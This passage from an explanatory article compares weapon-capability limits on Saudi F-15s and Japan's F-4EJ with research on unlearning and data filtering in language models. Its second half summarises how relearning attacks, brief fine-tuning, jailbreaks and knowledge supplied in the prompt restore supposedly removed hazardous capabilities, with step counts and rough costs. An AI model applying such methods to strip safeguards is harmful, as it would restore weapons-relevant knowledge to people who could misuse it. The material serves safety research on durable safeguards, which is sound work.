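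A sale of strike aircraft took two more years. The Saudis asked for 48 F-15Es and 24 of another version, the F-15H, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that officials might offer something slightly less capable to placate Israel and its American supporters. Opposition was still strong. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Pro-Israel Forces Ready to Fight Any Sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia* reported that 237 worried House members wrote to President George H. W. Bush, a year after a similar letter from 67 senators, almost exactly the number who had written to Carter.

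This time Bush went ahead, and in September 1992 he told workers at McDonnell Douglas that he would notify Congress of a sale of up to 72 aircraft (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He was in a close election campaign, and the company had run out of American orders for the F-15. Bents estimated that the $9 billion Saudi order and a smaller Israeli one would keep the production line open until at least 2000.

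The Saudi version, the F-15S, was a full strike aircraft with some deliberate weaknesses. It carried the same model of radar as the American F-15E, but Bents writes that its software would be "detuned" to delete ground mapping, some of its targeting functions and some of its defences against enemy radar. Defense Industry Daily's *The 2006 Saudi Shopping Spree* also describes a radar without computerised mapping, and says the night-vision and targeting pods were downgraded versions. Many of the weapons were older models.

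The missing map mattered because it was the F-15E's biggest advance over earlier F-15s. It was also an unusual thing to withhold. Brown had withheld equipment, such as racks and tanks, that a mechanic could have bolted on, whereas the F-15S already had the radar and lacked mostly code. In principle, a software change could have restored the map to the whole fleet at very little cost per aircraft, but the Saudis would have had to get the code from the United States or be able to write their own for a complex American radar.

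Further American sales gradually removed the reductions. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin signed a contract for Sniper pods, which produce sharper images at longer range than the originals, and Saudi crews had them ready for use by January 2010. A 2008 request for 900 kits to turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones became controversial in Washington and stalled.

In October 2010, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2010), which manages American arms sales, notified Congress of a much larger deal to supply 84 new F-15SAs and convert all 70 surviving F-15Ss to the same standard. The equipment list included 170 radars of a newer type, 158 Sniper pods and more than 4,000 guided bombs, a quarter of them using the kind of satellite-guidance kit that had caused the trouble two years earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *Saudi Arabia to purchase 84 F-15SA, upgrade current F-15 fleet* (2012) put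 the signed agreement at $29.4 billion. By February 2026 every F-15S had been converted, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Pushing F-15Ex Upgrade, New-Build Options For Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The weaker pods lasted about fifteen years from the first F-15S deliveries, and the weaker radar lasted longer. The United States replaced that radar instead of sending the missing software. The agency's notice lists hardware but not software settings, so it does not show whether the new radar has every function of the American version.

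In 1978, Brown told Congress that the United States did not intend to improve the ground-attack capability of Saudi Arabia's sixty fighters. In 2010, another administration proposed to sell Saudi Arabia one of the best-armed strike fleets in the world. Saudi engineers never had to defeat the restriction, because the US government repeatedly changed its own policy.

### Japan's F-4EJ

Japan took ground-attack equipment out of a design that already had it. In 1968 it ordered 140 F-4EJs, a version of the American F-4E Phantom, and Mitsubishi built all but the first two under licence. *F-4EJ fighter*, from Japan's Ministry of Defense, says the changes turned the F-4E into an interceptor by adding a data link. According to the aviation magazine AviaMagazine, the F-4EJ lacked in-flight refuelling, ground-attack capability and provision for the Bullpup, an air-to-surface missile. These omissions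 fit Japan's policy of maintaining forces only for self-defence.

Japan restored the capability in an upgraded version, the F-4EJ Kai (*kai* means "modified" or "improved"). It began the programme in 1982, flew the first aircraft in July 1984 and put the type into service in 1989, eighteen years after the first Phantoms arrived. The War Zone's *So Long, Samurai* lists a new radar, an "enhanced bombing computer", a Japanese anti-ship missile and, eventually, satellite-guided bombs. The ministry also credits the Kai with better anti-ship capability, and lists general-purpose bombs and air-to-surface missiles among the F-4EJ's weapons.

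The evidence that Japan restored the F-4EJ's ground-attack capability is stronger than the evidence that it removed it. The ministry confirms that Japan adapted the aircraft for interception but does not mention removing bombing equipment, and the word "enhanced" could mean that the original retained some kind of bombing computer. The F-4EJ probably lost most, but perhaps not all, of its ground-attack capability.

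If so, Japan restored ground attack with newer equipment rather than by refitting what it had left out. The F-4E's bombing equipment dated from the 1960s, and by the 1980s Japan could install a better computer and radar that also improved the aircraft as an interceptor. Because ground attack came as part of a general modernisation, the cost of restoring it cannot be worked out separately.

Japan also appears to have restored the F-4EJ's aerial refuelling equipment, since Difesa Online, an Italian defence magazine, describes the jets refuelling from American tankers during joint exercises. But Japan had no tankers of its own for many years, so its F-4EJs could refuel in flight only when American tankers were available.

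### Limits that lasted

The Saudi and Japanese cases are famous partly because the capability returned. Historians and journalists write about upgrades, but seldom about aircraft that retired without ever gaining ground-attack equipment. Because of this selection, the two cases show that such limits can be reversed but not how often owners reverse them.

Some less conspicuous limits seem to have lasted. Japan's upgrade programme covered 96 of the 140 F-4EJs it had ordered. Japan turned 15 others into reconnaissance aircraft, and the rest of the fleet apparently never received the new bombing equipment.

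The best candidate for equipment that was withheld and never supplied is the multiple ejection rack for Saudi Arabia's original F-15Cs and F-15Ds. Brown ruled it out in 1978 and again in 1980, Reagan left it out in 1981, and the published details of the later sales do not mention it for those aircraft, which Saudi Arabia was still flying in 2026. An unpublicised delivery is possible, and the 1987 announcement included an upgrade without listing its contents. But the Saudis also had less and less reason to ask for the racks, because once they had Tornados, and later the F-15S, fitting them to the older fighters would have gained little.

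## Experiments on removing capabilities after training

To find out whether a capability is gone from a model, researchers usually have to try to restore it. Nobody can yet check by reading the model's weights, the way an inspector can check a fighter for bomb racks by looking under its wings.

Modest further training can undo refusal training. *Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama et al., 2026) found that even ordinary training on medical questions weakened it. This is not very surprising, since refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is a better test of whether a developer can remove a capability from a finished model.

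### How RMU disrupts a subject

The best-known method for unlearning dangerous knowledge is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it along with a test of its effect, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The published version of the test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Because questions about real weapons would themselves be dangerous, experts wrote questions about related knowledge, such as the research somebody would need to understand first. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent.

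The proxy seems reasonable, at least for biology. The team had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the exam probably lacks knowledge that a weapon-maker needs, but one that passes may still be unable to put the steps together.

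RMU works on a model's internal activity. As the model reads, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list on to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless numbers at one chosen layer when the text belongs to the forget domain, and to leave the numbers alone otherwise. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

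L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens in forget-domain texts

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens in other texts

- h(t) is the activity that token t produces in the model under training.
- h₀(t) is the activity that the same token produces in an untouched copy of the original model.
- u is a direction chosen at random, and c sets how far along it the activity should go.
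- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is zero when they are identical.
- α sets how much the developer cares about preserving everything else.

If the list had only two numbers, a sentence about virology might produce (2, 5), and the random target c·u might be (6, 8). The forget term would then be (6 − 2)² + (8 − 5)² = 25. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this term, which moves the activity towards a point unrelated to virology, so the later layers receive numbers they can't use. For a sentence about cookery, the retain term starts at zero and grows only if the activity drifts from its original value.

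The first version of the paper, from March 2024, used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. It had the same two-part structure but calculated its direction by comparing the model's activity when told it was a novice with its activity when told it was an expert. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 42.9 to 24.9. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. RMU can do a similar job with a random direction, which is weak evidence that these methods scramble a model's activity rather than return the model to ignorance.

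Both methods were imprecise and damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li, Pan and colleagues did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they doubted the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The researchers did look for signs that the knowledge had survived. They trained a simple classifier to read answers directly from the unlearned model's internal activity, and it did barely better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers succeeded quickly on the original model, but after seven hours it was still producing gibberish from the unlearned one. In the first version of the paper, they concluded that CUT had done more than hide the information superficially.

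Both checks leave the weights unchanged, and Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address relearning in open-weight models. They designed the method mainly for closed models, whose owners can make them unlearn a subject just before putting them online.

### Telling hidden knowledge from newly taught knowledge

If a model that has undergone unlearning passes a virology exam after being retrained on virology papers, the knowledge may have been in its weights all along, or the model may have learned it afresh from the papers. It is similarly unclear whether the bombing computer in Japan's upgraded F-4EJ restored an old capability or added a new one.

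Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that separates the two. It rests on a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has truly removed that fact, then the weights would look the same, apart from random variation in training, had the correct year been 1949. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

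Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, even a perfect reader of the weights could not tell which year was correct.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the test estimates it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the dates of unrelated events.
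2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Divide the facts at random into two parts, T and V, and retrain the model on T alone.
4. Examine the model on V.

Retraining on T cannot teach the model the answers to V, because nothing in T reveals them. If the model recovers those answers, they must have been in the weights, and the retraining only removed whatever was suppressing the whole set. Deeb and Roger tested this reasoning on invented people with random birth years. When a model that had never seen any of these people was retrained on some of them, it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the others.

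They applied the test to Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion weights. Besides RMU they tried gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget texts while training it normally on others, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that it cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on the retain domain. The forget sets were twentieth-century dates, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured success as a recovery rate:

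recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method.

The 88 per cent recovery rate is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 65 per cent, the recovered score would be about 57. Guessing alone would earn 25 per cent, and subtracting that from both scores leaves 32 points out of 40, or about 80 per cent. Even after this correction, most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still there. In this respect the unlearned models resembled the early F-15, whose bombing mode was present but unused.

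Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain domain fell to 25 per cent, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates. They also showed that retraining can detect hidden facts by testing it on a model they had built to contain them. They taught the model birthdays by updating only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts intact. Unlearning lowered the model's score to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised its score on the others to 83 per cent.

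The results were different for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a short round of fine-tuning. RMU again hid nearly all of them, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such set of facts, but many researchers test unlearning on invented facts that they have just taught the model. Such tests may make a method look more robust than it would be against knowledge from pretraining.

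The method works better for separate facts than for skills. Testing whether a model has lost the ability to program would require dividing programming into parts where learning one does not help with another, and it is hard to see how to do that. Much of what people worry about with weapons and cyberattacks is this kind of skill.

Tamper resistance is simpler to measure. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading unlearning methods it tested. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and pretraining usually takes hundreds of thousands of them, so recovery takes a negligible fraction of the original computation.

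Deeb and Roger are wary of treating step counts as proof that knowledge was hidden, because there is no agreed number of steps that would indicate real removal. But recovering the knowledge takes little training, whether it was hidden or removed.

### Forgetting almost everything

One possible reason these methods fail is that they aim too narrowly. Sasaki and colleagues tried a broader method, Exclusive Unlearning, which needs no list of dangerous subjects. The developer specifies what the model should keep, such as the ability to answer medical questions, and tries to make it forget everything else.

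It does so by having the model write varied text, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Training then pushes the model's predictions on that text towards making every possible next token equally likely, at which point the output is noise. Meanwhile, the model trains normally on the medical examples.

On release, the results on harmful requests looked excellent. One small Llama model had answered about half of the harmful requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. After Exclusive Unlearning it answered almost none, and its medical scores stayed close to the original. But the method also removed most other abilities. A model with 7 billion weights that had solved 71 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems solved fewer than 1 per cent afterwards.

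Even this method's effect did not last. The paper reports that after a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. It concludes that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them, and recommends it only where nobody will train the model further. That condition rules out most open-weight releases.

### Training a model to withstand retraining

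A developer can simulate retraining attacks before release and train the model to resist them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model, measures how much of the unwanted capability comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack recovers less of it. A second training objective keeps the model useful. The researchers reported safeguards that held through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, far more than the methods in the study by Che and colleagues withstood. They also reported a type of fine-tuning that defeated the defence, as Deeb and Roger point out.

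In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and a related defence, RepNoise, which is meant to turn a model's internal activity on harmful material into noise. Both defences had looked durable in their developers' tests, but small changes to how the tests were run could make them fail. Some of these changes did not make the attack stronger in any obvious sense. Deeb and Roger found a similar weakness in a RepNoise model that its developers supplied. After a more thorough round of retraining than they had used elsewhere, it did as well on the forgotten material as the original model did after fine-tuning.

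*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) explains why even a genuine success can be misleading. A model may resist relearning a dangerous subject because it has become bad at learning anything. TAR's second objective would not reveal this, because it measures how useful the model is before the simulated attack, not how well it learns afterwards. People download open-weight models largely to adapt them, so a model that can no longer learn is a poor product even if it is safe.

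Their remedy, Update-Matched Unlearning, also simulates an attack, but it applies the same weight change to both the defended model and an undefended twin. Training then suppresses the answers the defended model is meant to forget, while keeping its other predictions close to the twin's. Any ordinary learning caused by the change appears in both models, so the defended model is not trained to resist it. If the twin had not received the change, the comparison would penalise the defended model for learning anything at all.

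The difference showed up in a test on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, trained by gradient difference to unlearn facts about fictional authors. The first column of figures gives the model's score on forgotten facts after retraining on other forgotten facts; lower is better. The second gives its accuracy after training on a new, harmless task, sorting news articles.

| Version | Forgotten facts after retraining | New task |
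|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| With rehearsal, twin unchanged | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| With rehearsal, twin changed to match | 25.0 | 85.2 |

The two defended versions resist relearning about equally well, but one of them has become worse at learning, which the first column alone does not show. The method worked less well on top of RMU, where it reduced the score on forgotten facts after retraining from 88.0 to 52.3, still far above the 13.7 at release. It did better on facts about real people, which the models had learned in pretraining. The corresponding score for RMU fell from 52.6 to 15.8. The models in the main experiments were all small, with 3 or 4 billion weights, and the rehearsals covered a limited range of attacks.

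### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

The methods described so far all modify the original weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, argue that those weights are the problem. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They first tested an ideal case, in which the teacher had never been trained on the unwanted material. A student that already had the knowledge learned to behave like this teacher, but a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. The knowledge did not return as easily when the student started from random weights. When the teacher is an unlearned model, its outputs no longer show the knowledge that remains in its weights, and a student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs.

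Training a fresh student takes a lot of computation, so one proposed compromise starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer partly scrambles the copy's weights with random noise, then trains it to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the knowledge that unlearning left hidden, but repairing the rest then takes more training. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation.

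This is the most convincing evidence that a developer can remove a capability after training, although the closest match to filtering came from small models on artificial language and arithmetic tasks. The team also found that distillation made unlearning more durable on WMDP. But at 60 per cent of the cost of training, the developer is largely building a second model, so the result is close to a limit where the capability was never learned. Few companies would pay that much to remove one subject from a leading system unless a regulator or a serious risk obliged them to.

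### Two proposals from 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for a less demanding method by studying which parts of a model's activity unlearning changes. They divided the activity into components and ranked these by how much they vary from one text to another. Unlearning mostly altered the few dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes. Changes to the many minor components were much more likely to survive retraining.

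Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation before applying an unlearning objective such as RMU's, so most of the change has to occur in other components. They used Deeb and Roger's test on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table gives scores on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6%, and on MMLU, where it scored 65.1%. "MLP Breaking" is another way of disrupting internal activity, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters each weight update to preserve what the model shares across subjects.

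| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

MCU alone hardly helped RMU. But combined with the earlier technique, it lowered the score after retraining to 31.6 per cent, not far above guessing, with almost no loss of general knowledge. In biology, the same combination left the score at 26.4 per cent, compared with 64.0 per cent originally.

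The paper emphasises the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which MCU reduced from 17.0 points to 5.7 in cybersecurity. That comparison overstates the improvement somewhat, because the version without MCU started below the level of guessing and so had further to climb. The fall in the final score, from 37.2 to 31.6, is a fairer measure. The details of the method also matter a good deal, since one slightly different way of choosing the components to remove left the biology score after retraining at 35.4, worse than without MCU. The main experiments cover only retraining, and the paper leaves jailbreaks and compression of the weights to later work.

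In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) pursue the more ambitious aim of stopping a released model from learning a subject it may never have known. When a network trains, the size of each adjustment depends on how strongly a small change would affect the output. Many of a model's units have a nearly flat response to strongly negative inputs, so a small change there has almost no effect and training makes almost no adjustment. The researchers try to push selected units into this flat region.

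The developer chooses the units by training a copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and noting which units become more active. The developer then discards the copy and trains the original model to keep those units' inputs strongly negative on forbidden material. Two other training objectives suppress answers on the forbidden subject and preserve ordinary performance.

"Sealing" is a strong word for the effect. In one model it reduced the average responsiveness of the selected units by about a quarter on forbidden material and by 11 per cent on ordinary text. The protection also varied between models. The team tried to teach six models facts about fictional authors and recorded each model's highest score for reproducing those facts while keeping at least 90 per cent of its general usefulness. Sealing reduced this score from 50.1 to 27.9 for the smallest Llama model, but only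 from 98.5 to 98.4 for the largest Qwen model, which has 9 billion weights. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights the score rose from 53.7 to 86.2, although at a fixed point during the retraining the sealed model was slightly behind the undefended one.

Those figures come from trials in which the defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors. When both had identical data, the score for the Llama model with 8 billion weights fell to 2.6, but the largest Qwen model still reached 96.1. The trials with different data are the realistic ones, because a company releasing a model can guess which subjects people will try to teach it but will seldom have their exact training material. In those trials, the defense gave the largest model almost no protection.

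### How much a passed test proves

The sealing study also tested the removal of WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B, where RMU did surprisingly well. After retraining, the RMU model scored 34.8 per cent on biology, against 65.4 for the undefended model and 34.1 for the sealed one. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, retraining raised an RMU model's biology score from 26.7 to 49.8. They used a different model, which may explain part of the discrepancy. It can't explain all of it, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the lost accuracy in a Zephyr-7B model supplied by RMU's developers. The studies also differed in the material and the amount of retraining. Someone who had read only the sealing study could reasonably have concluded that RMU is durable.

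Restoring a capability is stronger evidence than failing to restore it. If one attempt restores the capability, the safeguard fails against anyone who can make that attempt, even if it withstands others. If the attempt fails, the capability may be gone, or the researchers may have stopped too early or tried the wrong thing. Deeb and Roger describe a case that their own test would miss. A method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The facts would then appear to have been removed, although all of them were still in the weights.

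Developers can narrow the uncertainty by stating exactly which attacks a safeguard withstood, with what resources and on which models, as Qi and colleagues recommend, and by letting outsiders try other attacks. No set of trials can cover every method of retraining, though, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep trying new techniques for years after its release.

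## Experiments on keeping capabilities out during training

Most methods for removing knowledge of a subject from a finished model leave much of it in the weights. An alternative is to prevent the model from learning the subject during training.

Testing that approach is expensive because researchers must pretrain at least two models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For that reason, the models in these studies are small by current standards (the largest has 6.9 billion weights), and several studies remove a harmless subject as a stand-in for a dangerous one.

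### Deciding what to leave out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning the biology that the WMDP questions cover. Their main training set held about 410 million web documents, too many to examine each one closely, so they built a two-stage filter. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest and rejected those that looked relevant to weapons rather than merely biological. Building and running both stages added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

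In one test, the word search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues still used it alone for their strong filter, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage, which contained more scientific text. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final one, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Every model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once.

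Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data because they argue that filtering whole documents is too coarse. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English web pages, which suggests that a model can learn from fragments. A document filter must either leave such fragments in or discard all the harmless text around them. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and the neighbouring subject of biology as the one to preserve. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.

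They handled the medical tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering left as little knowledge of medicine as document filtering did, and it preserved more knowledge of biology. The method depends on accurate labels. When the researchers introduced random labeling errors, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

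Labels are less of a problem for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Public databases record the organism each protein comes from, so a filter can use this information. Maiwald and colleagues trained a series of these models, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, on 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 per cent of the entries, and their narrowest removed about 0.1 per cent. The results are relevant to systems already in use, because the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open filtered viral data out of the training data for their published models.

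### What the filtered models no longer knew

O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46 per cent on it, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

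| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filters brought them down to roughly the level of guessing, with little or no loss of general knowledge. On multiple-choice questions, however, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering such questions. An attack that altered the models' internal activity supports this, since it raised the multiple-choice scores but not the others. Some relevant biology may also have gotten past the filters. Even the unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a model that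 would otherwise become an expert.

Rathi and Radford expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown in computation. They report that for their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing medical tokens made training 7,000 times less efficient on medicine. The calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the filtered model's error on medical text.
2. Plot the error of unfiltered models against the computation used to train them, with both on logarithmic scales, and read off how much computation gives the same error.
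3. Divide the computation that the filtered model actually used by that figure.

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical error

If the filtered model used 7,000 units of training compute and an unfiltered model could match its performance in medicine with 1 unit, the slowdown is 7,000. Document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30.

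The factor of 7,000 probably depends on extending the curve below the smallest model in the study. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and under the usual rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size, the largest used only roughly 870 times as much computation as the smallest. The factor also describes how little medicine the model knows on release, not how much harder it is to teach it medicine afterwards.

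Other tests also showed that the model knew very little about medicine. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It answered ordinary health questions with statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and another language model judged its answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Its answers to non-medical requests were not much worse.

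In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues measured each model's error at predicting a hidden amino acid, in nats (natural-logarithm units). In the model with 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, which means the model gave the correct amino acid about 15 per cent less probability on average. The error on other proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats at any model size. The narrowest filter, which removed a fortieth as many entries, still raised the viral error by 0.102 nats.

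Both studies found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. This seems to be because larger unfiltered models get better at every subject in their data, while larger filtered models improve on the missing subject only as much as their general knowledge allows. The result is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but nobody has yet published a comparable pair of filtered and unfiltered models at the scale of a leading system.

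### Retraining a filtered model

A filtered model's ignorance at release is little evidence of how long that ignorance would last under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 24,453 scientific papers about the unwanted subjects, making two passes that totaled about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning up to that point, more than ten times as long as models protected only by changes made after pretraining.

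The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original. Circuit breaking is related to RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activity on a subject. On release, circuit breaking matched or beat filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contained no specialized biology. Fine-tuning on the same text did not restore the capability in the filtered models. An attacker therefore needs relevant data to undo filtering but may not need any to undo circuit breaking.

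O'Brien and colleagues do not regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle. Anyone with the equipment and skill for 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50 in chip rental.

They found a similar price for their own models. Fine-tuning on the withheld viral sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The most expensive case was the 3-billion-weight model, which needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) to match the unfiltered model's predictions. At $4 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, that cost between $47 and $79. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. They also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may account for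 some of the differences between sizes. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

Filtering sometimes beats unlearning by only a small margin. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model treated with RMU, measuring how much medical text each needed to regain normal performance. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The factor was 3 with loss masking and only 1.5 with document filtering. This last figure is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering. The two teams removed different subjects and used different tests, one counting errors on medical text and the other marking exam answers. Either difference could explain the gap.

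### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Someone who wants a filtered model's help may not need to retrain it, because the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the abstract was included, even though they had never learned the facts in training.

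Circuit breaking was much better at preventing this, because it disrupts how the model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. A model with both safeguards could neither recall the answers nor use the abstract properly. But every defence the researchers tried failed when they combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the person already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is reassuring for a single fact, but much less so for a task that requires combining many papers, which people increasingly give to models with search tools. The developer of a closed model can also make use of this weakness by keeping sensitive documents in a separate library and opening it only to customers it trusts.

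A second limitation is that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, but apparently much less well on general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a model doesn't need rare facts to be offensive.

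Developers therefore still need refusal training, so it matters whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it does not understand. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering seems to leave a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words, which the model can use as a cue for when to refuse. The cue is coarse, since the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

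### Suppressing a subject while the model trains

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether teaching filtered models false information would make the dangerous knowledge harder to relearn. They had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with false information and mixed the results into the final stage of training. The false papers slowed relearning slightly at best, and often improved the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even incorrect papers made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at guessing.

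Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler method. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the most medical ones, which held 20 per cent of the tokens. Then they pretrained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The ordinary steps kept improving the model's general ability while the ascent steps reduced its medical ability.

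To measure the effect, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a research database, until its error on other PubMed papers fell to that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. The RMU models had also gone through document filtering.

| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
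| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, and its advantage grew with every increase in size. General performance hardly fell. Performance in biology fell more, as expected given how much the subject overlaps with medicine.

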